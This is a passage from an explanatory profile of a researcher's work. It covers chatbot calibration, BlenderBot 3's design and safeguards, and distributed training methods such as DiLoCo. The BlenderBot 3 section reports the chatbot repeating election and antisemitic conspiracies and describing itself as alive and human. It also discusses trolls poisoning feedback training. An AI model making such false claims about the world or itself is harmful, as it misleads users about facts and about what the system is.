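Confident errors fell by about 95%, but the small rise in overall accuracy could be chance. The calibrator adds no facts, and the rewording step is meant to preserve the original answer's claim. For example, BlenderBot first answered that a garron, which is a pony, is a type of lizard. After calibration, it answered, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard." Most of the right answers were also hedged, with only 28 of roughly 190 still sounding confident.

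Changing how confident the chatbot sounded sometimes changed its answers too. When the researchers requested confident wording for every question, 7.7% of all answers were right, significantly more than the original 4.8%. This is probably because BlenderBot often avoided a question by admitting doubt and changing the subject, while a confident reply had to give an answer. Some of the improvement in calibration also did not depend on the calibrator. When the researchers requested doubt every time, a few answers still sounded confident, and 22.2% of those were right.

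It is also unclear whether the chatbot could in any sense detect its own errors. A calibrator given only the internal states for the question did almost as well as the full one, and so did a separate language model given only the words. Both may have learned only which kinds of question BlenderBot tends to get wrong, such as those beginning with "who", a possibility Mielke and colleagues acknowledged. They had tested one family of chatbots on English trivia, with a minimum reply length that ruled out a plain "I don't know". Even after calibration, 61% of the confident answers were wrong, and they warned that better calibration did not make such chatbots fit for most uses beyond entertainment and research.

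Models now know far more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has reached 67% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 50% gives 20 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 20.

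A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows much. On one version of Artificial Analysis' results page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate also differs slightly from linguistic calibration, because it measures whether a model answers at all, not how sure the answer sounds. Developers also have some reason to prefer guessing, since accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the firm's overall index and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

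### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

On 5 August 2022 Meta (formerly Facebook) put a chatbot on a public website. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described its design. Szlam was one of the paper's 18 authors, along with Weston and Boureau, but not one of the four joint lead authors. He had also been an author on BlenderBot 2, which could already search the web and keep a long-term memory.

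BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion weights and started from OPT-175B, a language model Meta had released earlier. A single network decided whether a message called for a web search, wrote the query, and copied a useful passage from the results. It could also store a note about the user, such as "I have a black cat". It then wrote its reply using the passage or the note.

The chatbot had several safeguards. Before the user saw a reply, the system checked it against a list of suspect words and ran it through a separate classifier trained on toxic comments and on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. If either check flagged the reply, the chatbot changed the subject. The system ran the same checks on the user's messages. It used prepared replies for self-harm and medical topics such as covid. Only adults in the United States could take part, and they had to agree not to provoke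 offensive replies on purpose.

Users of BlenderBot 3 could give any message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, and the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done better. The team had already used paid workers to test which kinds of feedback help most. A version of BlenderBot 2 gave good replies 33.2% of the time. Training on free-form comments raised this to 37.0%, and training on corrections to the step that had failed, such as a bad search query, raised it to 42.0%. Combining those corrections with thumbs up and down gave 47.0%. The released BlenderBot 3 had learned from the paid workers' corrections, while the public's feedback was for later versions.

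Training a chatbot on public feedback is risky because some people will praise the worst replies. In a simulation where half the users were trolls, ordinary training led to an error rate of 31%. The best method, which judged each user's whole record as well as each message, cut the rate to 12%. The researchers still wrote that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new conversations before studying how the training had affected its safety. They published the smaller models openly but released the largest only on request, because they expected larger models to have more potential for misuse.

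In early use, people flagged about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. That figure is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot was offensive, because users rated only about 7% of its messages and the calculation counts every unrated message as acceptable. Among the rated messages, users flagged about 2.3% as rude or inappropriate. When the team tested the model without its outer safeguards, automatic tools flagged 1.1% of its replies in ordinary, safe conversations and 27.8% when the other side was abusive and trying to provoke it.

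Reporters found bad replies within days. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022), the chatbot claimed in one conversation that Donald Trump was still president, and in another called it "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy. In *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, Thorbecke (2022) reported that it described itself as "alive" and "human". A filter trained mainly to catch abuse probably catches few politely worded falsehoods. The earlier problem of inconsistency also returned, with the chatbot approving of Joe Biden in one conversation and supporting Bernie Sanders in another.

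Joelle Pineau, who led fundamental AI research at Meta, replied on 8 August in a note that Meta AI (2022) added to its announcement. Pineau called some of the responses painful to see, but argued that public demonstrations were necessary for building robust chatbots and that Meta would use the conversations to improve this one. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, found the defence fair but worried that testing only with Americans would introduce an American bias. Pineau also reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, or nearly 290 messages in the first few days.

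## What has he worked on at Google DeepMind?

Szlam was at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by November 2023, when *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) described a way to train one language model in several places at once. All nine authors, including Szlam, gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation. He most likely moved there after August 2022, when BlenderBot 3 came out under Meta's name. The DiLoCo experiments must have taken a while, so the middle of 2023 is a reasonable guess for the latest date he could have moved. Publication dates don't narrow it further, because papers often appear long after the work is done. For example, ML Anthology lists a 2024 paper that he wrote with Sukhbaatar, his colleague from Facebook.

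A March 2025 paper still lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind. The latest evidence of where he works is from April 2026, when he was on a project team drawn from Google DeepMind and Google Research.

Most of his known work there is about spreading training across many groups of chips. He did it with Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, first author of the video paper at Facebook, and Arthur Douillard, first author of *DiLoCo* and two of its successors.

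### Training with few exchanges

Developers train a large language model on thousands of chips at once. In the usual method, synchronous training, each group of chips computes a gradient from different text, and all the groups average their gradients before any of them takes the next step. The groups exchange data every few hundred milliseconds, so the chips have to be close together with very fast connections, and one broken chip can hold up all the others.

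DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each group of chips, called a worker, train by itself for a long stretch. One round has four steps:

1. Every worker copies the current weights of the shared model.
2. Each worker trains its copy for 500 steps on its own share of the text. It uses AdamW, the standard optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) for language models.
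3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and the system averages these differences over all the workers.
4. A second optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model.

A run of 100,000 steps then needs 200 exchanges instead of 100,000.

Suppose one weight of the shared model starts at 10, and after 500 steps one worker has moved it to 8 and another to 7. The differences are 2 and 3, which average 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.7, the second optimizer lowers the weight by 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, to 8.25. A learning rate of 1 would give 7.5, the average of the two workers' values, as in an older method called federated averaging.

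The example leaves out momentum, which carries part of each update over into later ones, so changes in a consistent direction build up. Douillard and colleagues used Nesterov momentum with a learning rate of 0.7, and found that plain averaging performed poorly.

Their main test used a model with 150 million weights and C4, a standard collection of web text. They trained the model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then continued in one of four ways. The table shows time and computing as multiples of what one worker needs for 64,000 further steps.

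| How training continued | Exchanges | Time | Computing and text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | none | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Synchronous, eight times the text per step | 64,000 | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 128 | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | none | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than synchronous training with 500 times fewer exchanges. But as the last row shows, a single worker that used the same amount of computing to train for more steps produced a better model, though it took eight times as long. Adding workers beyond eight also helped little. With 64 workers, and eight times the computing, perplexity fell only to 14.96.

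The method worked well despite disruption. When each worker had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by at most 2.1%. Giving the workers different kinds of text made little difference by the end of training. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. These experiments used models with at most 400 million weights, about a thousandth the size of the leading models at the time.

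Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), including Szlam and Douillard, then tested larger models in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They carefully tuned both DiLoCo and synchronous training at each size, up to 2.4 billion weights, and had the DiLoCo workers exchange updates every 30 steps. The table shows the percentage by which DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of synchronous training. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

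| Weights in the model | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +3.9 |
| 550 million | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

A single worker has no other workers to average with, so its advantage must come from the second optimizer. But splitting the work makes the model worse. Going from one worker to eight raised the loss by 4.0% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. This penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two workers the second optimizer eventually more than offsets it. Charles and colleagues predicted that two workers would beat synchronous training above several billion weights, and runs with 4 and 10 billion weights matched the prediction.

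In the new tests, eight workers did worse than synchronous training at every model size, so the advantage they showed in 2023 looks less general. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 models trained on far more text for their size.

### Slower connections and smaller workers

DiLoCo's workers rarely exchange data, but when they do, they send every weight at once and then wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), which Szlam and Ranzato again coauthored, divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanges them at different times to spread out the traffic. For example, with two fragments, each exchanged every 100 steps, the first goes out at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The workers keep training while a fragment is in transit, then blend the version that arrives with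 their own.

They also cut each number sent between workers to 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its exponent, which in effect rounds it to a power of two. They found no loss of quality from the rounding, even in models with billions of weights.

In a simulation, a connection of roughly 1 to 5 gigabits per second was enough for workers to spend 95% of their time computing, whether the model had 1, 10 or 100 billion weights. Synchronous training needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second for those sizes. A larger model doesn't need a faster connection because there is more time to send each number. Doubling the width of a square matrix means four times as many numbers to send, but about eight times as much work to multiply two such matrices.

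Every worker in these systems must still have room for the whole model. *DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had each worker train only one path through a larger network. Szlam was the last author, and he, Ranzato and Jiajun Shen received credit for equal leading contributions. The network has several levels of modules, and a path uses one module from each level, so two levels of 16 modules give 256 paths. Before the main training, a classifier uses the first 32 word pieces of each document to assign it to a path. Szlam and Ranzato had used a similar approach for images in a 2017 paper with Sam Gross. In DiPaCo, each worker then trains a path on the documents assigned to that path, and DiLoCo averages the changes to each module over the 16 paths that share it.

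Each path had 150 million weights. Together, the 256 paths reached a perplexity of 11.38, matching the 11.41 of a single network with 1.3 billion weights, and training took 45% less time. To get that score, the researchers had to let the system switch paths every 64 word pieces during the test. When it used one path for the whole text, perplexity was 12.22.

DiPaCo also used far more computing than an ordinary network of the same quality. The researchers designed it for a world in which chips are cheap and fast connections are scarce, and they acknowledged that the opposite was true at the time. In the long term, they hoped for a system of modules that many groups could keep extending, so that a new model wouldn't have to start from nothing.

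Another difficulty is that fast workers have to wait for the slowest at every exchange. In *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, which ML Anthology lists as a 2024 workshop paper, Szlam, Ranzato and Douillard worked on updating the model without waiting for every worker.

### When a worker fails

If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 1.2 million chips will have a failure about every 26 seconds, so waiting for failed workers would waste a lot of computing time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which the other workers carry on when one fails.

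Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles led the project. The paper lists Szlam as a partial contributor. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the company's announcement of 23 April, Douillard (2026) thanked him and others for support and advice.

A central program called the syncer holds the shared model and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. The team divided the model into 24 fragments, and the syncer updates one of them at each step. It needs a report from at least one worker, and it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It then combines the versions it has.

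A failed worker has no weight in the update, but a slow one keeps training, replaces each fragment when a new version arrives, and contributes when it can. After a long failure, a worker copies the current state from another worker and rejoins.

The syncer also gives less weight to workers that have processed less data. A worker's weight is the number of word pieces it has processed since it last received the fragment, multiplied by the number it processed per step. Suppose one worker has processed 24,000 word pieces in 24 steps, while another has lost half its chips and processed only 12,000 in the same number of steps. Their weights are 24,000 × 1,000 and 12,000 × 500, so the first worker gets 80% of the total weight and the second gets 20%.

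In one test of the brief wait, the team combined two kinds of chip with different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight workers, the system did useful work 84% of the time. When it went ahead with whichever worker reported first, that rose to 100%, but the average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. With the brief wait, the system still did useful work 100% of the time, and the scores were 55.3 and 37.0.

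The team had to simulate very large systems because its own experiments ran on thousands of chips, not millions. The table shows the percentage of system time that went into useful work if each chip fails once a year.

| System | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, can't continue without failed chips | 72 | 27 | 18 |
| Synchronous, can continue without them | 88 | 58 | 40 |
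| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers | 98 | 88 | 80 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 workers | 99 | 93 | 86 |

In the announcement, Douillard compared the 88% with 27%. The 58% in the second row is a fairer comparison, because Google already had methods for continuing without failed chips.

The team also trained real models while simulating these failures. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion word pieces at the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests. Synchronous training under the same conditions gave 69.7 and 59.4. The two methods also gave similar results without failures, for models of up to 9 billion weights.

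Because workers can join at any time, the system can use chips that are free for only part of the day. When the team increased the number of workers from 4 to 16 for half of the computation, training took 38% less time. Synchronous training took 20% less time with the same extra chips, but it was no faster when the extra chips were only enough to double the system's size.

According to the announcement, Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reported that training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation, but gave no test scores for the model.

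### Extra computation without extra text

Szlam was also the last author of *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation* (Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues, December 2024). Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps first, but this is slow because they produce one word piece at a time. The paper describes a way to give a model extra computation that doesn't appear as text.

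As a transformer processes text, it stores the keys and values it needs for attention in a cache. In the new method, a second network, called the coprocessor, takes this cache as input and produces a set of additional vectors in a single pass. The original model adds these vectors to its cache and then answers as usual. It can use them like the cached entries for words, though they don't stand for any words.

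The coprocessor starts as a copy of the original model, which stays frozen during training. The researchers pick 128 random places in the text, insert the coprocessor's vectors there, and adjust the coprocessor so that the frozen model gets better at predicting the next 16 word pieces. The gradient can pass through these vectors, as it could through the memory network's weighted average, but a choice between written words would block it.

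Liu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model with about 2 billion weights. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Added vectors | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21.38 | 52.00 |
| 4 | 22.67 | 52.45 |
| 16 | 24.72 | 52.34 |
| 32 | 26.76 | 54.61 |
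| 64 | 31.43 | 56.70 |

Asking the unaided model to think step by step raised its GSM8K score only to 23.20%. The researchers also tried 32 vectors that were the same for every question, using the same training data and set-up. The model scored 22.37% with these and 26.76% with 32 vectors from the coprocessor, so much of the benefit seems to come from fitting the vectors to the question.

The assisted model used more compute than the unaided one, because the coprocessor is a second network of the same size with its own long training run. A version that trained only a small set of added weights reached 24.03% with 32 vectors. Gains varied by task. With 64 vectors, accuracy rose from 16.50% to 18.56% on harder competition mathematics but barely changed on a test of social common sense.

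The researchers suggested that a coprocessor could run in the background before anyone asks a question, going over the text the model has already processed. In these benchmark tests, it ran only once, at the end of the prompt.
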